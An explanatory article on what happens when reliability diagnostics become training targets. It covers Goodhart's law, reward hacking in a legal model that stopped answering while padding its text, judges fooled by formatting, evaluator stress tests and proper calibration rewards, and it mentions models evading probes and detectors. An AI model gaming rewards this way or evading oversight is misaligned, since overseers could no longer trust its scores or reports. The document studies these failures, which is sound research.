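# Reliability diagnostics as training targets

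## What a diagnostic measures and what training on it changes

A reliability diagnostic is a measurable signal that people treat as evidence that they can trust a machine-learning model. One example is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Another is agreement, which people use because they think a model that gives the same answer ten times in a row probably has some basis for it. Some diagnostics are based on the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought. Others are based on signs of dishonesty in the numbers that the network computes internally.

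People can use such a signal to monitor a model, or they can train the model to improve the signal, for example by rewarding calibrated confidence or penalising the model whenever a dishonesty detector fires. Training on the signal is appealing because the signal is easy to obtain, while the property it stands for is hard to measure. But this training also puts the signal's value as evidence in doubt. When the detector didn't fire, that was evidence of honesty because the two went together in models that hadn't been trained to avoid triggering it. After the training, the model may have become more honest, or it may just no longer trigger the detector when it is dishonest.

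### The terms, with an exam and a prompt

Suppose a school wants to know whether a pupil understands chemistry. Nobody can observe that understanding, which is the property, directly, so the school sets an exam. The exam is a diagnostic, a measurable signal that serves as evidence of the property. A high mark is the signature, the reading that a pupil with the property normally gives. If the school then awards scholarships by exam mark, and pupils change what they do to raise their marks, the mark has become a target. For a model, a training target is a quantity that developers train the model to raise or lower, whether they write it as a loss term, a reward or a penalty.

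*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes how a pupil can raise a test mark by studying the material, learning tricks that suit the test's format, or cheating. Only studying adds understanding. The paper quotes Daniel Koretz, who wrote a book on educational testing and counted seven kinds of test preparation, three of which advocates of high-stakes tests want to see.

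A certificate is stricter than a diagnostic. It is a check that a model can pass only if a stated property holds, however the model came about. The exam is no certificate, since a cheat can pass it. Multiplying two numbers together does certify that they are factors of a third, and it makes no difference whether someone worked the factors out, guessed them or copied them. (Machine learning has some certificates too, such as mathematical bounds on how far a model's output can move when its input changes slightly.)

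*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a language model identified defects and gave its reasons, and a judge passed or failed those reasons. A revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by having the model adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change. The pass rate was the diagnostic, and sound judgement about defects was the property it was meant to measure. Changing the instructions, with no change to the model's weights, was enough to raise the pass rate without improving the judgement.

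This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a stricter, formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which performance on the true objective has to fall. The defect finder would not meet that definition, since it got no worse. But anyone who believed the 80 per cent figure would still have been badly misled, which is the failure that matters for a diagnostic.

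### How training changes a model

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and its activations are the intermediate values computed for a particular input. In gradient training, developers define a loss, a number that is low when the output is what they want. They compute the gradient, which gives the change in loss that a small nudge to each weight would cause, then move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many thousands of times. Raising a reward is the same operation with the sign reversed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) stress in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that neither is guaranteed to succeed, because the network may be too limited to represent the best solution, the data are finite, and the search stops early. So a model trained to improve a diagnostic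 may improve it on the training questions and much less elsewhere, even without faking.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished output. The model, called the policy, produces several answers, and a scorer gives each one a reward. The update then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, using the current average. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average. The scorer can be a person, a program or another network, because the update uses only the scorer's rewards.

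Developers often add a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when they are identical and grows as $P$ puts weight on outputs that $Q$ makes rare. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence of the current policy from the original one, and a larger $\beta$ means a shorter leash. The penalty does not make the scorer any more accurate. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied it, true quality depended only on how far the policy had travelled, and the penalty worked much like stopping early (they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings).

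A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements. During the model's training, the probe can be left unchanged (frozen) or updated as the model changes (refitted). Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.9 means the probe orders nine in ten such pairs correctly, and 1 is perfect. An AUROC applies only to the activations it was measured on, so if training rearranges them, the old figure no longer describes the probe's performance.

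### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The worry about targets is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

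As a slogan this lumps together several mechanisms that call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*:

- Regressional: choosing a high reading also chooses for error in the reading. The best-calibrated of a hundred model versions on some test set is partly well calibrated and partly lucky in its questions.
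- Extremal: the relation between diagnostic and property held over the ordinary range and breaks outside it. Agreement between answers tracks correctness while a model agrees with itself on some questions and wavers on others, and is worthless once it gives one fixed answer to everything.
- Causal: the diagnostic and the property were correlated, but pushing on the diagnostic does not push on the property. Careful answers tend to be long, and an instruction to write more makes answers longer without making them more careful.
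- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the diagnostic. A model that has aims of its own, and information about a dishonesty probe, could keep its deception in a form that the probe misses.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. Both can arise from selection alone, but causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that it disappears if one only selects among cases that already exist.

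### What a high reading is worth when the error is random

The regressional case is the mildest of the four and also the only one that is always present, since no diagnostic is exact. It has a simple formula. Let $x$ be the property, measured from its average, and let the diagnostic be $d = x + e$, where $x$ and the error $e$ are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. For normal variables the best guess of $x$ from $d$ is a straight line through the origin whose slope is the covariance of $x$ and $d$ over the variance of $d$. The error is independent of $x$, so the covariance is just $\mathrm{var}(x)$, and

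$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid d]=d\cdot\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(e)}.$$

Suppose a developer has many versions of a model and picks one that scores 2 points above average on a diagnostic. If the measured property and the diagnostic's error have equal variance, the version's expected true advantage is 1 point. If the error variance is a quarter of the property's, the expected advantage is 1.6 points, and if it is three times the property's, 0.5 points. The chosen version is still the best choice, but its score overstates its advantage. Developers can address this by using one diagnostic to choose a version and a second, with independent error, to estimate how good it is. For the same reason, they keep a held-out diagnostic out of training so that it can still serve as evidence afterwards. If the two diagnostics share their errors, the second score will also be too high.

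Dropping the independence assumption changes less than one might expect. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let $x$ and $e$ covary by an amount $c$, and the slope becomes $(\mathrm{var}(x)+c)/(\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(e)+2c)$. With equal variances, the slope is still exactly one half for any $c$, except in the degenerate case where $x$ and $e$ cancel. They call the normally distributed case benign, provided the property varies more than the error. Among the highest readings, the correlation between diagnostic and property approaches zero, but the expected property keeps rising.

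The shape of the error distribution matters much more. A heavy-tailed error has extreme values that are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. When a sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one very large term is responsible. If the error has a heavy tail and the property does not, an extreme reading almost always combines an extreme error with an ordinary $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under these conditions, the expected property given a reading above some threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises, which eliminates the gain. A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this, because a policy can greatly raise its average reward by producing an extreme output very occasionally, which barely increases the divergence.

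It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 outputs from a chat model, scored them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for errors with thicker tails. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than about the top half may be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

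A diagnostic with a ceiling, such as a pass rate, cannot have an infinite error, but it can still put the wrong thing at the top. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| | Chance of producing it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Middling answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
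| Bad answer with a flashy feature | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary output, reward and quality are positively correlated, so the reward would look acceptable in a validation study. But a model that fully maximised the reward would raise its average reward from 0.55 to 0.64 and lower its average quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

A similar effect appears in real training curves. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The gold score rose and then fell, whereas with only regressional error it would have risen whenever the imitation's score did. When they selected the best of several answers, the gold score followed $k(\alpha-\beta k)$, where $k$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so it peaked at $k=\alpha/2\beta$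 and declined after that. They attributed the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal effects, and thought their models were too weak for adversarial effects to play any part.

### Five ways to use a diagnostic

The formula for $\mathbb{E}[x\mid d]$ describes choosing from a fixed population. Training does something else, because it alters the thing that the diagnostic measures. If an update raises $e$ by one point and leaves $x$ alone, the reading goes up by one point and the formula credits the model with an improvement that never happened. How far a diagnostic can shape a model therefore depends on how people use it. From least influence to most:

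1. Reading it. Someone looks at the signal and forms an opinion. The model stays as it was.
2. Selecting by it, which means choosing among finished answers or models without sending the signal back into training. Best-of-$n$ sampling is the standard example: draw $n$ answers and keep the top scorer. This can only return what the model already produces, and its KL divergence from the original is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, about 10 even for 60,000 draws. Rare flaws do surface, though. In the three-answer example, the best of 35 draws is the bad answer slightly more than half the time.
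3. Filtering training data by it. Developers keep the examples that score well, and the model learns from those. The diagnostic's preferences now get into the weights, but only by way of texts that already existed.
4. Rewarding it. The model produces answers, the diagnostic scores them, and training makes high scorers more common, round after round. Each round starts from a changed model, so behaviour that was once too rare to matter can build up.
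5. Differentiating through it. If the diagnostic is itself a smooth function of the network's output or activations, as a probe is, developers can put it into the loss and compute for every weight which direction improves the reading. No sample has to stumble on a way to do so first.

None of the steps on the list makes a diagnostic useless, but they differ in how many ways they let a model improve its reading without gaining the property being measured.

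### Two routes to the same reading

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who has a hidden attribute $x$ and can spend effort $a^+$ on improving it or $a^-$ on gaming the test. The observable feature is $x+a^++a^-$, so both kinds of effort raise it equally, but only $a^+$ adds to the attribute. In a single test, the person chooses whichever kind is easier per unit. The model assumes this is gaming, as does most research on how people respond to algorithmic decisions. For a language model, $a^+$ corresponds to acquiring the property the diagnostic is meant to measure, and $a^-$ to imitating its signature. The diagnostic registers only their sum, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

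*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) largely explains what makes one route "cheaper" than another in reinforcement learning. In the simplest setting it analyses, the push that training gives an answer equals the answer's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. An easy route is therefore one that the model already takes fairly often and that scores well when it does. In the three-answer example, the average reward at the start is about 0.552, so the good answer gets a push of 0.49 × 0.068, or 0.033, and the bad one gets 0.02 × 0.088, or 0.0018. Training moves toward the good answer about nineteen times as fast, even though the bad one has the higher reward. If the two probabilities are swapped and the rewards stay the same, the bad answer gets a push about 33 times as large as the good one's.

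This involves no intention to deceive. Wahi notes that the model doesn't need to represent the flaw in the scorer, because repeatedly keeping what scores well is enough to cause this.

With the probabilities exchanged, reward and quality are no longer positively correlated at the start, so nobody would have adopted that reward as a diagnostic. A signal tends to gain a reputation for reliability when imitation is rare, and that rarity gives some protection at first if training works from sampled answers. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards on improbable outputs barely affect the result, but only for a limited length of training. In the original example the bad answer still scores highest, and long enough optimisation would reach it. Differentiating through the diagnostic gives less protection, since the gradient can act on the reading directly, without a rare answer having to be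 sampled first.

Whether people improve or game a test depends partly on its design. Raising the pass mark does not help much by itself. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the overall pattern of behaviour depends on the relative effort and effectiveness of the two actions, and moving the threshold only changes who does which. Measuring several things at once can help more. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a class with a test and homework, where studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one. An hour of cheating then earns more than an hour of study if only the test counts (3 points against 2), but less if the grade is the sum of both marks (3 against 4). When skills last and people care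 about later rewards, as in the repeated tests of Huang and colleagues, improvement can be worth choosing even if it takes several times as much effort as gaming.

Training on an imperfect signal plausibly distorts a model's effort to some degree, but it does not follow that more of this training leaves the model worse than less would have. Some authors think that training eventually takes the imitation route whatever the design. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) calls reward hacking a structural inevitability, based on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that agents shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) optimised imperfect rewards across a wide range of small simulated environments and found the typical pattern, in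 which true reward first rises and then drops, in 19.3 per cent of its experiments. The environments were grid worlds and random decision problems, so the percentage itself will not carry over to language models.

A less accurate reward can be a better training target. Shang and colleagues show that accurately giving credit for partly correct answers can hold a model back if it starts out much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. Training then settles on partly correct answers and can stay there for a very long time. Wrongly scoring those answers as failures can make the true reward rise faster.

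## A legal model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer

Legal writing is recognisable because it cites cases, uses terms of art and runs long. A program can count all three far more easily than anyone can check a legal argument. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used those counts as the entire reward for a language model. Few developers would train a legal assistant this way, but the reward is simple enough to work out by hand what it favours, and the questions have known answers. The experiment therefore shows plainly how a signature can diverge from the property it is supposed to indicate.

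### The reward and the result

For an output $y$, the reward was

$$r(y)=1.0\,\tilde c(y)+0.7\,\tilde l(y)+0.3\,\tilde w(y),$$

where $c$ is the number of citations, $l$ the number of legal terms and $w$ the number of words. The tilde means that each count enters as its distance from the original model's average, in standard deviations, with a cap of 3 in either direction. Whether the output answers the question correctly, or at all, does not enter the formula.

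Sahoo and Shenk used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. The questions came from *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 162 legal reasoning tasks. Sahoo and Shenk chose 16 tasks with yes-or-no answers, on matters such as hearsay, jurisdiction and consumer contracts. They trained on 476 questions, with eight outputs per question, and tested on 320 others, 20 per task. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and limited each output to 256 tokens, the word pieces in which a language model writes.

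| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 320 questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of outputs with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among those answers | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per output | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per output | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per output | 107 | 193 |

All three rewarded features rose, and accuracy collapsed on every task, to zero on nine of them. A missing answer counts as wrong, and missing answers account for the whole drop, since 0.109 × 0.657 is 0.072. In one example, about a contract clause, the original model wrote only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words on the doctrine of severability and never answered. (That output contained no citations and no legal terms, only length.)

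Accuracy fell early in training, from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45 of 476, on a smaller held-out set of 84 questions. The logged KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01 during those steps. The training included a KL penalty, but a model can evidently stop answering questions while diverging very little from the original.

### Why the answers disappeared

One reading is that the model learned not to commit itself. Sahoo and Shenk call this the Saul Goodman effect, after the television lawyer, and offer a proof that never answering is an optimal response to the reward. The proof assumes that an output's surface features don't depend on whether it gives an answer. Under that assumption, a policy that never answers earns exactly as much as any policy with the same features, because the formula ignores the answer. It earns more only when compared with policies whose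 answers tend to be short. Adding "Answer: Yes" to an essay makes it two words longer, which should raise the reward very slightly, as long as there is room.

The other possible explanation is that the outputs had no room for the answer. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than fits in 256 tokens. The average output grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. Because the prompt asked for the answer last, an essay that reached the 256-token limit lost its answer line.

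Both readings predict the result, long texts that stop without an answer, and every test used the same 256-token limit. Running the trained model again with a larger limit would help to tell the two readings apart. If the answer line came back, the limit had been cutting it off, and if the essays ended naturally without one, the model had learned to leave it out. Sahoo and Shenk leave that run to future work. They recommend asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below the length that fits within the token limit, and they also suggest rewarding correctness. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under the formula, while the average output late in training scored about 1.0, so a terse correct answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to score as high.

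The trained model answered too few questions to show whether it kept its legal ability and merely withheld it. Accuracy among answered questions rose from 0.556 to 0.657, but the trained model answered only about 35 questions and got 23 right, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 49 to 79 per cent. On the smaller set it answered five and got one right. Sahoo and Shenk called the collapse "not a capability failure but a strategic one" in an earlier abstract, but were more careful in the later version.

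The 35 answered questions are also not a fair sample of the 320. In the per-task results, 18 of them came from just two tasks, and the original model's accuracies, weighted to the same mix of tasks, average about 59 per cent. So the answered questions don't show that ability was lost, and they are weak evidence that it survived, because the original model scored close to chance on these tasks and had little ability to lose.

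### A warning score with the same ingredients

Sahoo and Shenk also built a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to expose this kind of training failure. It uses citations, legal terms and length to rate how lawyerly an output looks, from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.836 to 0.982.

The score did give a warning about style, but it would have done so whatever had happened to the model's reasoning. It is the logistic function of a weighted sum in which length dominates. One more citation adds about 0.037 to the sum and one more word about 0.023, so two words outweigh a citation. A 193-word output with no citations or legal terms scores about 0.985, whether it contains a careful analysis or padding. Since the training reward also favoured length, it pushed the score toward its ceiling. Before training, scores on the smaller set ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and higher scores were slightly associated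 with wrong answers. Afterwards, almost every output scored near 0.99, so the score could no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The measures that used the true answers did better. Sahoo and Shenk logged a second reward, not used in training, that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. At the end of training, its rolling correlation with the surface reward was −0.020, so higher surface rewards no longer went with correct answers. Their Regret Gap, which is the gain in surface reward minus a scaled gain in true reward, ended at 1.097. A score built only from citations, terms and length could not have shown either result.

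These measures can miss failures too. Before training, the model was right on 50 per cent of questions and wrong in a formatted answer on 40 per cent, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards the average was about 0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the average reward fell by only 0.07 because outputs without an answer replaced wrong answers as well as right ones. The Regret Gap also sets its scale from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards move together there, but accuracy fell to 0.333 during that period. Plain accuracy exposed the failure much more clearly, as did the share of outputs that contained an answer, which can be computed without an answer key.

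The citation check failed because it was too easy to pass, not because it simply repeated the reward, which counted citations regardless of their form. The check tests whether a citation has a plausible form, for example a year between 1789 and 2025, and it passes a case name if each party's name has at least three letters. On the smaller set, the program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's outputs, and all 12 passed. One was *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Another, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Some of the 12 may be real cases, since the program shortens names, but confirming that would require searching a case database.

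The check's average score after training was 0.107, mostly because outputs with missing citations, or none it could parse, scored zero. Sahoo and Shenk, who designed the check, misread this average in an earlier abstract, which reported that 89.3 per cent of citations were structurally implausible hallucinations. The later version withdraws that claim.

### Shared judges, criteria and tastes

Real reward models do more than count words, but they have related weaknesses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change one feature at a time, then compared reward models' preferences with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness, but in only about 15 per cent for list formatting, because people like lists too.

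A diagnostic can share such a weakness with the reward even if nobody wrote it into a formula. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained several models on general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4o judging their answers. GPT-4o also judged one of them, Qwen3-4B, on SimpleQA, a set of questions kept out of training. It marked 31.3 per cent of the model's answers correct, against 5.3 per cent for the original model, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer. The trained model had learned a style of headers, bullet points and "Key context" sections that GPT-4o tended to mark as correct. Repeating the judgement five times gave nearly the same result each time, so the error was not random noise.

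Changing the judge doesn't help if the criteria stay the same. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a verifier that scored each answer against a written list of criteria. Three frontier models from other families then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors it should avoid.

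An evaluator not used in training can also happen to favor the same features as the training judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus whenever an output showed a chosen feature. A model trained with a bonus for praising its own answer scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a model trained without any bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator rewards some of the same habits, though they did not test this directly.

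### The Evaluator Stress Test

Su confirmed the formatting problem by having GPT-4o reformat the answers without changing their content, then judging them again. The original model's score on the training benchmark, HotpotQA, rose from 24.0 to 31.3 per cent. The trained model's score fell from 50.7 to 46.7 per cent, presumably because its own formatting suited the judge better.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this idea into a general procedure. It takes an output and produces five variants that change only the form, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, with the length kept within 5 per cent. It produces five more that paraphrase the content or extract its key information and keep the layout. The judge scores all of them. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average drop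 in score when the form changes, and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average drop when the content does, then

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A $G$ above 0.6 suggests that the output owes its score mostly to form.

The judge gave two of the paper's examples almost the same score, 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9. For the output people rated 7.9, changing the form lowered the judge's score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35 and the output passes the test. For the other, changing the form lowered the score by 0.31 and changing the content *raised* it by 0.12. The resulting $G$ of about 1.6 is correctly over the threshold, but it is outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1 because the formula works as intended only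 when both drops are positive.

Another difficulty is that the content variants must pass automatic checks that they mean the same as the original, so the test never makes an answer substantively worse. A judge that scored only substance should give a faithful paraphrase about the same score as the original. With so little difference between those scores, even a small effect of form would push $G$ toward 1. The test is therefore better evidence that a judge responds to form than that an answer lacks substance.

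Akter and colleagues evaluated a system that combines the stress test with two other detectors, one of which tracks whether the judge still agrees with people. They used 1,200 examples that people had labelled, about 17 per cent of them gamed. Averaged over tasks and judges, 71.7 per cent of the cases the system flagged were gamed (precision), and it caught 75.2 per cent of the gamed cases (recall). The headline figures of 74.2 and 78.6 per cent match the results for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. The stress test makes a modest contribution, since removing it lowers the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694.

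The paper also credits the test with 78.4 per cent precision and 81.7 per cent recall in games and simulated control tasks. Those figures come from six detectors that do not perturb anything, and *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported them without a stress test.

On its own, the test caught 76.4 per cent of gaming that depended on format, but only 18.3 per cent of fabricated citations and 14.2 per cent of confident falsehoods, which remain when the layout changes. The detector that tracks agreement with people caught about 70 per cent of both, but it needs human ratings. When Akter and colleagues trained models with a description of the test and instructions to evade it, precision fell from 74.2 to 65.9 per cent and recall from 78.6 to 68.7 per cent.

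The stress test would probably have missed much of what went wrong in the legal model. The test's form variants keep the length nearly constant, so they would leave the padding in place. The test also rarely catches fabricated citations, so it would probably miss any invented case names.

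## Calibration error as a training target

The legal reward counted features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. Calibration error is a more demanding target because it compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. In the experiments below, confidence is a number that the model writes alongside its answer.

Few answers in a test share exactly the same confidence, so to measure calibration researchers sort the answers by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence:

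$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,|a_k-c_k|,$$

where bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, $a_k$ is the share of them that are right, and $c_k$ is their average confidence.

### Zero error without useful confidence

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and reports 70 per cent confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A second model reports 90 per cent confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and reports 50 per cent on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Its ECE is also zero, but someone who acts only on its 90 per cent answers will be right nine times in ten. The AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first model and 0.74 for the second.

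The Brier score also distinguishes the two models. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant model scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The other model scores 0.09 on the half of its answers it is more confident in and 0.25 on the rest, for an average of 0.17.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains the difference with a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973. If all the answers in a group share one confidence value, and $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy, then

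$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error and is zero for both models. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.21 for both. Resolution, which ECE has no term for, measures how far confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. It is zero for the constant model and 0.2² = 0.04 for the other, which accounts for the whole difference.

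A low ECE may also not carry over to other questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can be calibrated on a set of questions but badly miscalibrated on parts of it. If the constant model had the same accuracies of 90 and 50 per cent on the two halves of a set, its 70 per cent confidence would be 20 points too low on the first half and 20 points too high on the second.

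Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that ECE may fall during reinforcement learning just because accuracy rises. A model that always reports 90 per cent confidence has an ECE of 0.30 when it is right 60 per cent of the time, and zero when it is right 90 per cent of the time. *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score because calibration on average does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

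### Truthful confidence in a fixed answer

As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and ECE is not. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports confidence $q$. The expected Brier penalty is

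$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The model can't change the last term by changing $q$, so its best report is $q=p$.

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. For example, the expected absolute difference between confidence and outcome is $p+q(1-2p)$, which is linear in $q$, so the best report is 100 per cent whenever $p$ is above one half and zero whenever it is below. The logarithmic score, which is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is proper like the Brier score.

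### When the model also chooses the answer

A language model produces the answer as well as the confidence, so it can also improve its score by changing the answer. If the reward is the negative Brier penalty and the model's reported confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being correct, it earns $-p(1-p)$ on average. This is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Gibberish with zero confidence therefore earns as much as a correct answer given with full confidence, and more than a good answer with a truthful confidence of 90 per cent, which earns −0.09 on average.

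*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which closes this gap by adding one point for a right answer. If the model reports its true chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward becomes $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its true chance of being right.

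*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an equivalent reward in a different way. Suppose each user relies on an answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, gaining $1-t$ if the answer is right and losing $t$ if it is wrong. Averaged over thresholds uniform from 0 to 1, a right answer with confidence $q$ is worth $q-q^2/2$ and a wrong one $-q^2/2$. These values are half the RLCR rewards.

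The balance between the two parts matters. The table shows the expected reward for truthful confidence under four schemes. Giving up always gets a reward of 0.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
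| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give a general condition under which a model never gains by lowering its chance $p$ of being right. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the scheme is proper, the slope of the expected reward at $p$ is $f(p)-g(p)$, so the condition is that right answers are rewarded at least as much as wrong ones at every confidence level. Correctness plus Brier meets this condition, but because the difference is $2c$, which falls to zero at zero confidence, any heavier weight on the Brier term breaks it.

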